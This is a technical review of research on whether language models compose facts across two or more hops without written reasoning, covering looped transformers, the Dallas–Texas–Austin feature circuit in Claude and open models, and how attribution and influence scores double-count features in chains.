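Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned larger models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 693 invented chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included two-hop questions. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance.

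Two interventions failed to help. In the first, the researchers trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24. This should have worked if the order of the facts were the only obstacle, but it also lowered accuracy on the single facts, which weakens the evidence. In the second, they added a training penalty that pushed the state at layer 10 to represent the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the training chains but not for new ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether representing the bridge entity early is enough.

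Models did succeed in three settings:

- Both facts appeared in the same training document.
- Both facts appeared in the prompt.
- The first fact was invented, and the model had learned the second in its original training.

In the third setting, Llama learned facts about fictional people, such as that one person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. Accuracy averaged about 20%, compared with about 65% on the real facts alone. Since the people were fictional, the model can't have memorised the answers.

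Small models show a similar asymmetry. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, they could use an isolated fact as the first step of a question but not as the second. Real facts about Scala may well have served as second steps in Llama's original training text. If that explains Llama's success, the model should fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues did not test this order, since they always put the invented fact first.

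### Too few examples, or memorised answers?

Which facts appear as second steps seems to matter more than the number of two-hop examples. Balesni and colleagues' models may have seen too few two-hop questions. Wang and colleagues found that the speed of generalisation depends on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts, not on the total amount of data. Their main experiment had 7.2 questions per combined fact, whereas Balesni and colleagues had one question for every two facts. But the Scala experiment used no two-hop questions in fine-tuning and still partly worked, and raising the ratio never helped Wang and colleagues' models with isolated facts.

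Models may also learn two-hop reasoning slowly from ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose prompt gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a year. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no model with 8 billion parameters reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

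Memorised shortcuts mainly make models look better than they are, but can also delay learning. Once a model has memorised the answers to its training questions, learning the two-step method barely improves its predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that models eventually switch to that method because a second copy of the facts takes less storage than a separate answer to every question.

After removing likely shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the best models combined known facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Models might identify years in later layers than countries. Or training text may state facts about countries more often than facts about years, which would give models more practice at looking up facts from a country.

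### One entity in two forms

Balesni and colleagues propose a different explanation, that the model's two representations of the bridge entity don't match. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to use "Hay" as an input. A vector that works for one purpose may not work for the other. In the invented model above, Texas could appear early enough, at layer 9, but in a direction that the capital lookup doesn't use. Two features labelled "Texas" might then have different effects, and only the one for the name as an input would lead to Austin.

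*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* provides some evidence for this. In an ordinary 8-layer model, the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the state for the entity's own token at layer 1. When the researchers retrained the upper layers on isolated facts supplied as hidden states instead of tokens, accuracy rose substantially. However, this retraining also stores the facts in the upper layers, so Wang and colleagues' account predicts the same improvement.

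Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data, showing each fact a second time with a placeholder token that moved it to the position of the second step in a two-hop question. Accuracy on isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect, but it did not rise when they moved only the isolated facts. They hypothesize that the model needs a shared format to connect isolated facts with combined ones.

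Another approach adds "identity" examples, which train the model to map each bridge entity to itself. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, two-hop reasoning requires these examples because the representations of the source and bridge entities otherwise stay nearly perpendicular. But according to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), models trained this way tend to go directly from the source entity to the answer, so their success is weak evidence about how models combine two separate reasoning steps.

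Separating lateness from mismatch requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Back-patching changes when the vector is available but not the vector itself, so its successes suggest that some bridge vectors are already in a usable form. A second test would use only failed questions where Texas is readable before the model looks up capitals, since lateness can't explain those failures. If replacing the hidden state with the one for the name "Texas" at the same layer corrected the answer, the form of the original vector would be the likely cause of the failure.

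### Models that reuse their layers

A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers several times in one forward pass:

$$h^{(r+1)}=f_\theta\left(h^{(r)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(r)}$ is the set of hidden states after $r$ passes through the stack $f_\theta$. If Texas appears at layer 18 in the first pass, layers 10 to 15 can use it in the second pass.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-layer stack on the same kind of task that Wang and colleagues used. With one pass through the stack, the model failed completely on isolated facts, but with two or more it learned to combine them. An ordinary 8-layer model, as deep as two passes, found the bridge entity but still failed at the second hop. Adding layers is therefore not enough if they don't store the necessary facts. Extra passes at test time also let looped models answer questions with more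 hops than they had seen in training, though too many passes made their predictions worse.

Looping changes how the model represents the bridge entity, as well as when. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looping raised the similarity between the bridge state and the entity's own state from about zero to 0.81. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both facts were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 74–79% and 62–66%, respectively.

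*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that an ordinary looped transformer remained far from perfect, especially on isolated facts. The second pass can use every layer again, so if the first pass has found the bridge entity, finding it too late is unlikely to be the cause. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) introduce looped models called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, much as if the prompt had named it. When they trained Baton to predict only the answer, two of its three variants were almost perfect on bridge entities that had appeared in no two-hop training question. This is the clearest support for a mismatch, although it comes from small models and synthetic data.

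Language models are normally trained to predict every token, but Wang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues trained theirs to predict only the final entity. Zhang and Chen found that standard, looped and DiscoLoop models trained to predict every token answered almost none of these questions correctly. Baton's accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model still recalled both facts. Correcting the timing and form of the bridge entity may therefore not be enough in ordinary training.

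### How well do current models do?

Accuracy without written reasoning has risen quickly. *ImplicitHop* and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* both use facts that models learned in training. The second includes questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of its two-hop questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% with filler tokens, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 60%. On three hops, GPT-4 scored 3.9% and Opus 4 7%, and every model was at or near chance on four. Many of the bridge entities are numbers, so the poor results that Yang, Kassner and colleagues found for years don't reflect a fixed limit.

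Models do much better when the prompt supplies the facts than when they must recall them. In *ImplicitHop*, the three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions from facts in the prompt, even with invented names and 16 distracting chains. When they had to rely on memory, they answered at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. But supplying the facts isn't always enough. When given a random network as a list of links, the same models named a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time.

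OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to go further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes an informal test of 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts per prompt and no reasoning tokens. In one set of questions, the model must identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The questions in this set differ in how they identify the city.

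| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The post estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops without written reasoning, compared with two or three for Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that the gain extends beyond such puzzles. It estimates that Astra has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 15–40 minutes, also without written reasoning.

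Astra's improvement over Sol on multi-hop questions may come partly from looping, which means reusing layers. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra does this, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited how much it does so. The post about Astra's multi-hop results argues that even a little looping could help by giving the model another chance to retrieve facts from early layers. But Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from looping.

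## What does a feature circuit for a two-hop question look like?

A feature circuit is a map, usually for a single prompt, of the features that contributed to an answer and how they influenced one another. It is meant to show which components produced the information "Texas" and which later components used it, whereas hidden states can show only where "Texas" becomes readable. If a model answers the Dallas question in two steps, the map should have Texas features between those for Dallas and those for Austin.

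### Five features in one layer

An early attempt, with the Kobe Bryant prompt, used features from only one layer, in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The Anthropic researchers ablated each active feature and also used attribution to estimate its effect on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Attribution multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the preference changes along the feature's decoder vector. The two methods found the same top five features, but ranked them differently. These features were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers.

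Selecting only the most active features would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten that attribution ranked highest. On the prompt about the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features mattered most, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors.

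The five features look like the steps of an answer, but one layer can't show their order. They all read the residual stream at the same depth, so none can have activated another. Earlier layers may have derived Los Angeles from the Lakers and then California from Los Angeles, or they may have retrieved all three directly from Bryant's name. Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only how each feature affects later layers.

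Features from a single layer can also fail to show the steps entirely. On some other prompts, the researchers found mainly features for the words of the prompt or for the upcoming output. They suspected that most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

### The Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To follow the steps across layers, Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features, covering every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstruction and kept the original model's attention patterns on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised reconstruction error of about 22% for their largest Haiku CLT. The researchers add error nodes, which have no interpretation, to make up the difference, so the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

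The next step is to build an attribution graph, whose nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each edge estimates the direct effect of one node on another. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Since hundreds of nodes can remain, the researchers group related features by hand into supernodes and treat each supernode as a single node.

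The "capital" supernode shows how loose these groups can be. Lindsey and colleagues describe four features in it that are most active on the exact word "capital". Another feature is also active later in questions about state capitals, and on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another responds to words for "capital" in several languages. These features respond to different inputs, but on this prompt they all seem to represent the idea of a capital.

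The "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups contain output features. Researchers recognise these by the words they promote, because the text that activates them may have no clear pattern. Three of the paths between the groups matter most here:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin
- Dallas → say Austin

The first two paths together form the two-step answer. The Texas features supply the state, and the "say a capital" features supply the kind of answer required. Both push the model towards "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features and partly through direct connections to the output.

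In the third path, the shortcut, Dallas features promote "Austin" without going through any Texas feature. But a Dallas feature could carry some information about Texas. If so, part of this path would be two-step reasoning that the CLT did not separate.

### Inhibiting and swapping the groups

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature in the group to a negative multiple of its normal value. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

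Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself made the model continue with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to work out the state and the kind of answer required at least partly separately.

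The Dallas result doesn't distinguish the two-step path from the shortcut, because both begin with the Dallas features. Replacing the Texas features with California features is a better test. The Oakland graph, which supplied the California features, has the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". After the swap, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the Dallas features were still present and could promote "Austin". The state features can therefore override the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show how much each path normally contributes, because the researchers set the activations themselves.

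Swaps with other places worked too, but those where the new features did not represent a US state needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit already active on the prompt. This makes sense if later features respond to a particular US state and not just any place with a capital, especially as the prompt still contains the word "state". The required strength could also depend on how many of each place's features the researchers had found, since they would have had to inject an incomplete set more strongly.

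### Do open models have the same circuit?

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so independent tests need models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of such models, along with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used the *circuit-tracer* library to repeat the California swap on Gemma 2 2B. They found a group of Texas features in the graph for the Dallas prompt and a group of California features in the graph for the Oakland prompt. They then multiplied the Texas features' activations at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The intervention covered layers 16 to 21, which were late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

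| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |

The top answer changed as it had in Haiku, although the probability of "Sacramento" was still well below 100%. "San" probably begins another Californian city name, such as San Francisco or San Diego. If so, the injected features partly promoted California in general instead of only supplying the state for the capital lookup. The remaining 8.7% for "Austin" could come from a shortcut like the one in Haiku or from Texas information that the intervention missed.

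Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reproduced the circuit without a sparse dictionary. They argue that researchers have underestimated individual neurons. With a better attribution method, about 200 MLP neurons could account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement test. When they asked the chat version about Dallas, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

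The match with the Haiku groups, which Arora and colleagues call striking, is weaker evidence than it appears because they chose and sorted the neurons by hand, already knowing the earlier result. Their steering experiments are more convincing. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons had high attribution scores, so a component can contribute to an answer without determining it.

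They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, steering could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The bridge entity was therefore present in the model and close to being its answer. These results are better evidence for a general two-step method than the Dallas prompt alone.

Neuronpedia now lets users steer features and groups of features directly from a graph. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* shows this on two steps of the Dallas circuit and announces graphs for another open model, Qwen3-4B.

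The reproductions have worked better on some prompts than on others. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations found that attribution graphs of open models reproduced many of the original findings but had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. The mechanisms in these smaller models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. In many cases, there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

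### What is inside the Texas group?

A diagram of the circuit groups different features into a single box labeled "Texas". One of these features in Haiku is active on text about law and government in the state. Lindsey and colleagues note that this legal and governmental focus hardly matters when the question is about Dallas, though it could matter a lot on another prompt. The label "Texas" describes what the feature contributes here much more precisely than it describes what activates the feature.

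In the open models, a group can be spread widely over the layers. The table lists each member's layer, counting from 0, in the Gemma graph that Hanna and colleagues link to and in Arora and colleagues' Llama circuit.

| Group | Gemma 2 2B features (26 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B neurons (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| State | 0, 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
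| Dallas | no group | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 7, 16, 17, 21 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | no group | 30, 31, 31 |

All six Texas features in Gemma are active at the token "Dallas", and the one at layer 20 also appears in the graph at the final token, "is". They can't all play the same role, because the layer 4 feature can influence almost the whole network, while the layer 20 feature can influence only the last five layers. The layer 20 feature is also too late to affect three of the four "say a capital" features. An arrow from the Texas box therefore combines connections that start at very different depths.

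Even so, the six Texas features may not represent six separate steps, because the number of features depends partly on the type of transcoder used. Hanna and colleagues describe using a CLT, but Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists the graph they link to as using a separate transcoder for each layer. Per-layer transcoders can produce amplification chains like the Copenhagen one, which a CLT might represent as one early feature that writes to many layers.

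The Texas feature at layer 4 is active very early, on a prompt that never names Texas. It could simply be responding to Dallas as a Texan city, so it may not count against the idea that only later features respond to descriptions. Testing a prompt with "the mayor of Dallas" would help to check this.

In Llama, too, it isn't always clear whether a neuron represents a city or its state. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has the description "various Texas locations", and the other responds mainly to Houston. The first could easily have gone into the Texas group, which would then begin at layer 5 instead of layer 6, so where the first hop seems to end depends on how the neurons are labeled.

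### What does grouping hide?

Ameisen and colleagues form supernodes by hand, grouping features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. They acknowledge that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

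The researchers mislabelled features even in simple addition, and they suspect that in less structured language tasks they are "conflating many roles played by features at different depths" under broad labels. Their examples are "unknown entity" and "harmful request", but the concern applies to any group of features that spans many layers, including the Texas group. An early Texas feature might identify the state from the city, while a later one might prepare the lookup of its capital.

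Features that seem to concern the same word can work against each other. Haiku has a feature in a late layer that becomes active when "Austin" is a likely next word and makes the model less likely to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Grouping this feature with the "say Austin" features because they are active in similar places would have combined features with opposite effects.

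*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead proposes grouping features by how they behave when tested against concepts chosen in advance. Texas features that respond to different references could then stay in separate groups. The idea came partly from a manual study of the Dallas graph, in which the author spent several days annotating printed activations.

Regrouping can't recover features that are missing from the graph, however. An attribution graph normally includes only features that are active on its prompt, so if Haiku has a Texas feature that responds only to the name "Texas", it can't appear in the graph for "the state containing Dallas". The Texas group therefore can't show how many other Texas features failed to respond. Researchers could check for such features by comparing this graph with the one for "Fact: the capital of Texas is". Texas features that appear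 only in the second graph may be ones that miss indirect references, if researchers confirm that pruning didn't remove them from the first.

### How typical is the Dallas circuit?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases and call them a biased sample. They say that even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

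The quarter is a rough estimate across many kinds of prompt, not the share of two-hop questions that Haiku answers this way. Models could use a similar circuit on many prompts where the graph is too incomplete to show it. They could also rely more on shortcuts, or on changes in attention, which these graphs don't explain. Arora and colleagues' 50 questions make it less likely that Dallas is a special case, but they are all about state capitals, common facts with a very regular structure. The Dallas circuit shows that a model can combine a bridge entity with a requested relation in a single forward pass. We don't yet know how often models do this on less familiar questions.

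## How do attribution methods divide credit among features in different layers?

The graph of the Dallas circuit in Gemma 2 2B has six Texas features, in layers 4 to 20. The early ones can contribute to "Austin" partly by activating the later ones. Attribution methods give each feature a score, but adding up the six scores to measure the features' total contribution may count the same evidence several times.

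### Direct and total effects

A feature's direct effect on a target passes through no other feature. Its total effect also includes paths through other features. Suppose an early Texas feature directly adds 1 point to the model's score for "Austin" and is also the only thing that activates a late Texas feature, which adds 3 points. The early feature then has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 4. The late feature's direct and total effects are both 3.

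When researchers remove the early feature, they measure its direct effect if they hold the late feature at its original value, and its total effect if they let the late feature change.

The choice of nodes in the graph determines which effects count as direct. If the graph left out the late feature, all 4 points would appear as a direct effect of the early one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs of the difference in computation between two models and lets attribution pass through the base model's own MLP layers. An edge in these graphs therefore includes effects that a transcoder graph would split into separate steps.

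### Estimating total effects with gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They treat each SAE feature as a node and define its effect on some measure $m$ of the model's output by an intervention:

$$\text{IE}=m\left(x_{\text{clean}}\mid do(a=a_{\text{patch}})\right)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

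Here $a$ is the feature's activation, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the original prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the activation on an altered prompt. For the Dallas question, the altered prompt could name Oakland, and $m$ could be the log-probability of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin". The paper calls this the indirect effect, a term from causal inference, because it is the part of the prompt's influence that runs through the feature. The indirect effect is also a total effect in the sense used above, because everything after the feature can respond to the change.

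Attribution patching estimates this effect from the slope of $m$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}=\nabla_a m\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the features at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. The estimate is poor where the slope changes. For example, if $m$ rises one-for-one with a feature's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at an activation of 3 is zero. Attribution patching then gives the feature no credit, although setting its activation to zero would lower $m$ by 1.

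Integrated gradients averages the slope over $N$ points between the two activations:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}=\left(\frac1N\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

With $N=10$, the points in this example are $0, 0.3, 0.6, \ldots, 2.7$. The slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, so the estimate is $0.4\times(0-3)=-1.2$, while the true value is −1. The method takes more computation, partly because it can't handle two features in parallel when one affects the other.

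Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching estimated the effects of most features accurately but gave estimates that were too low in the first MLP layer and early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients. Attribution patching alone can therefore distort comparisons between layers. For example, an early Texas feature could look less important than a late one only because the approximation is worse in early layers.

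A sparse feature circuit keeps the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, together with the strongest connections between them. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are", fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining half of it required about 1,500 neurons. The test excluded the first two layers because components there typically handle specific tokens, and the test sentences contained different words.

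The connections need a correction. A feature $u$ in the residual stream can affect a feature $d$ one layer later either directly or through attention and MLP features in between. Marks and colleagues subtract the second kind of path:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u\to d)=\nabla_d m\left(\nabla_u d-\sum_k \nabla_k d\,\nabla_u k\right)(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}})$$

The sum runs over the intermediate nodes $k$. An edge score therefore covers only the effect that doesn't pass through those nodes, but node scores are still total effects. If the residual stream carries "Texas" unchanged through five layers, each layer's SAE can have its own Texas feature, and all five could get nearly the same score for the same information.

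### Why transcoders make direct effects linear

SAE features have another problem, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out to solve. Let $z$ be a feature before an MLP layer, $z'$ a feature after it, and $y$ the MLP's activation. The usual attribution is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

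The last factor changes with the input because the MLP is nonlinear. A Dallas feature might strongly promote a Texas feature on one prompt and barely affect it on another, so a researcher who had studied only the first prompt couldn't predict the effect on the second.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse layer:

$$z(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}),\qquad TC(x)=W_{dec}\,z(x)+b_{dec}$$

Take a feature $i$ with decoder vector $d_i$ and a feature $j$ in a later layer with encoder vector $e_j$. At the same token, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

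$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so it describes the connection for every prompt. Feature $j$ still has its own ReLU, but it passes its input through unchanged while $j$ is active.

Two nonlinear steps remain between the features. One is attention, because features can change where a head attends, and the other is normalisation, which divides the stream by a number that depends on the whole vector. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants and approximate normalisation as multiplication by a constant. A feature at "Dallas" then contributes to a feature at "is" through attention head $h$ by

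$$z_i\,\alpha_h\,(e_j\cdot W_{OV}^{h}d_i)$$

Here $\alpha_h$ is the weight with which "is" attends to "Dallas", and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the fixed matrix that the head applies to what it copies. If the activation is 2, the attention weight 0.5 and the final product 3, the contribution is 3. Doubling the activation doubles the contribution, as long as the attention weight stays the same.

### Edges in a cross-layer transcoder graph

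Ameisen and colleagues extend this to CLTs, whose features can write to many layers. The activations at layer $\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The second equation adds up what the features of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers write to layer $\ell$.

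The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

$J$ describes how a vector travels from layer $\ell$ to the target, by staying in the residual stream or moving through attention heads with their weights held fixed. The weight is "virtual" because the model has no single parameter for it. The source writes to several layers before the target reads the stream, so the sum combines those contributions into one edge. Open-source tools such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) use essentially the same score.

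A target's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation $h_t$, the value before the threshold:

$$h_t=\sum_s E_{s\to t}$$

A late Texas feature with a pre-activation of 4 might get 3 from Dallas features, 1.5 from "state" features and −0.5 from everything else. For this one target, the contributions add up to the full pre-activation, and nothing is counted twice. Only direct effects count, so if the Dallas features' contribution of 3 passed through an early Texas feature instead, no edge would connect Dallas to the late Texas feature.

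### How influence counts a chain more than once

To include the longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide each target's incoming edges by their total:

$$A_{ts}=\frac{|E_{s\to t}|}{\sum_r|E_{r\to t}|}$$

$A$ contains the one-step paths, $A^2$ the two-step paths and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

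Now consider a small graph. Texas feature $T_1$ is the only input to $T_2$, which is the only input to $T_3$. The output gets half its input from $T_3$ and half from an unrelated feature $U$. With rows as targets, columns as sources and the order $T_1,T_2,T_3,U,\text{output}$, the matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of each power gives the influence of each feature on the output through paths of that length.

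| Paths to the output | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ($A$) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two steps ($A^2$) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps ($A^3$) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All paths ($B$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each feature has an influence of 0.5. The three Texas features therefore account for 1.5 of the summed influence of 2, or 75%, although Texas supplies only half of the input to the output.

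Each score is correct by itself. The scores can be interpreted using a random walk backwards from the output, in which the probability of stepping to a source equals that source's share of the input. A feature's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. Half of all walks go through Texas, and each of those passes through three Texas features. The sum of 1.5 is the average number of Texas features on a walk, so it depends on how many features the chain has. A chain of nine features that supplied only a tenth of the evidence would account for half of the summed influence.

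Repeated counting can also affect which features remain in a graph. The published pruning algorithm sorts nodes by influence and keeps them as long as the running total stays within a set share of the sum, 80% by default. Suppose Texas supplies 52% of the output's input and $U$ supplies 48%. The three Texas features then hold 76% of the summed influence, and adding $U$ would take the total past 80%, so the algorithm would keep all three Texas features and drop $U$, which supplies nearly half the input. Real graphs have far more nodes, so the cutoff is less coarse, but long chains still take up more of the 80%.

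Later work uses this kind of measure. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports the fraction of total influence that belongs to features shared by two graphs. If those features form longer chains than the rest, that fraction will overstate how much of the evidence the shared features carry.

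### Positive and negative contributions

The absolute values cause a separate problem. A feature that makes "Austin" less likely gets as much influence as one that makes it more likely by the same amount, so a feature with a high score may either support the answer or suppress it.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studies individual neurons and attention channels instead of sparse features. In 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. With absolute values, thousands of components seem necessary to account for one prediction, but measured against the net contribution, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction in the paper's main model. The net figure can hide real opposition, so it would be safest to report the positive and negative contributions of a group of Texas features separately.

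Oskin also measures an example of repeated counting. One can estimate how many components lie within two steps of a prediction by multiplying the number of direct contributors by the typical number of sources each one has. Because contributors share sources, this product counts a shared source once for each contributor that shares it. The estimate was 1.6 to 9.8 times the real number, with a median of 3.6.

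### Separate ablations don't add up either

Ablation avoids the approximations in these graphs, but it still gives overlapping credit to the features in a chain. Suppose the output score is 10, with 5 points coming through the Texas chain and 5 from $U$.

| Removed | Score left | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ only | 5 | 5 |
| $T_2$ only | 5 | 5 |
| $T_3$ only | 5 | 5 |
| All three Texas features | 5 | 5 |
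| $U$ only | 5 | 5 |

Removing any one of the three Texas features breaks the whole chain, so their separate effects add up to 15 points, more than the entire score. Removing all three together lowers the score by 5 points. When features back each other up, adding their separate effects understates their combined effect, and the sum can be zero.

Oskin points out that contributions along different paths can be added if they are signed and the system is close to linear. This holds even when the paths share edges. In the small graph, Texas lies on a single path, so it has only one contribution to add, which is 5 points. Counting that path once for every feature on it would be a mistake.

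Influence is still a reasonable guide to single features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablation effect. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did.

### Measuring what enters or leaves a group

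To measure how much the Texas features contribute as a whole, researchers can treat them as one group and count only the edges that cross the group's boundary. In the small graph, the edges from $T_1$ to $T_2$ and from $T_2$ to $T_3$ stay inside the group. Only the edge from $T_3$ to the output leaves it, and that edge's weight, 0.5, is the group's correct total contribution.

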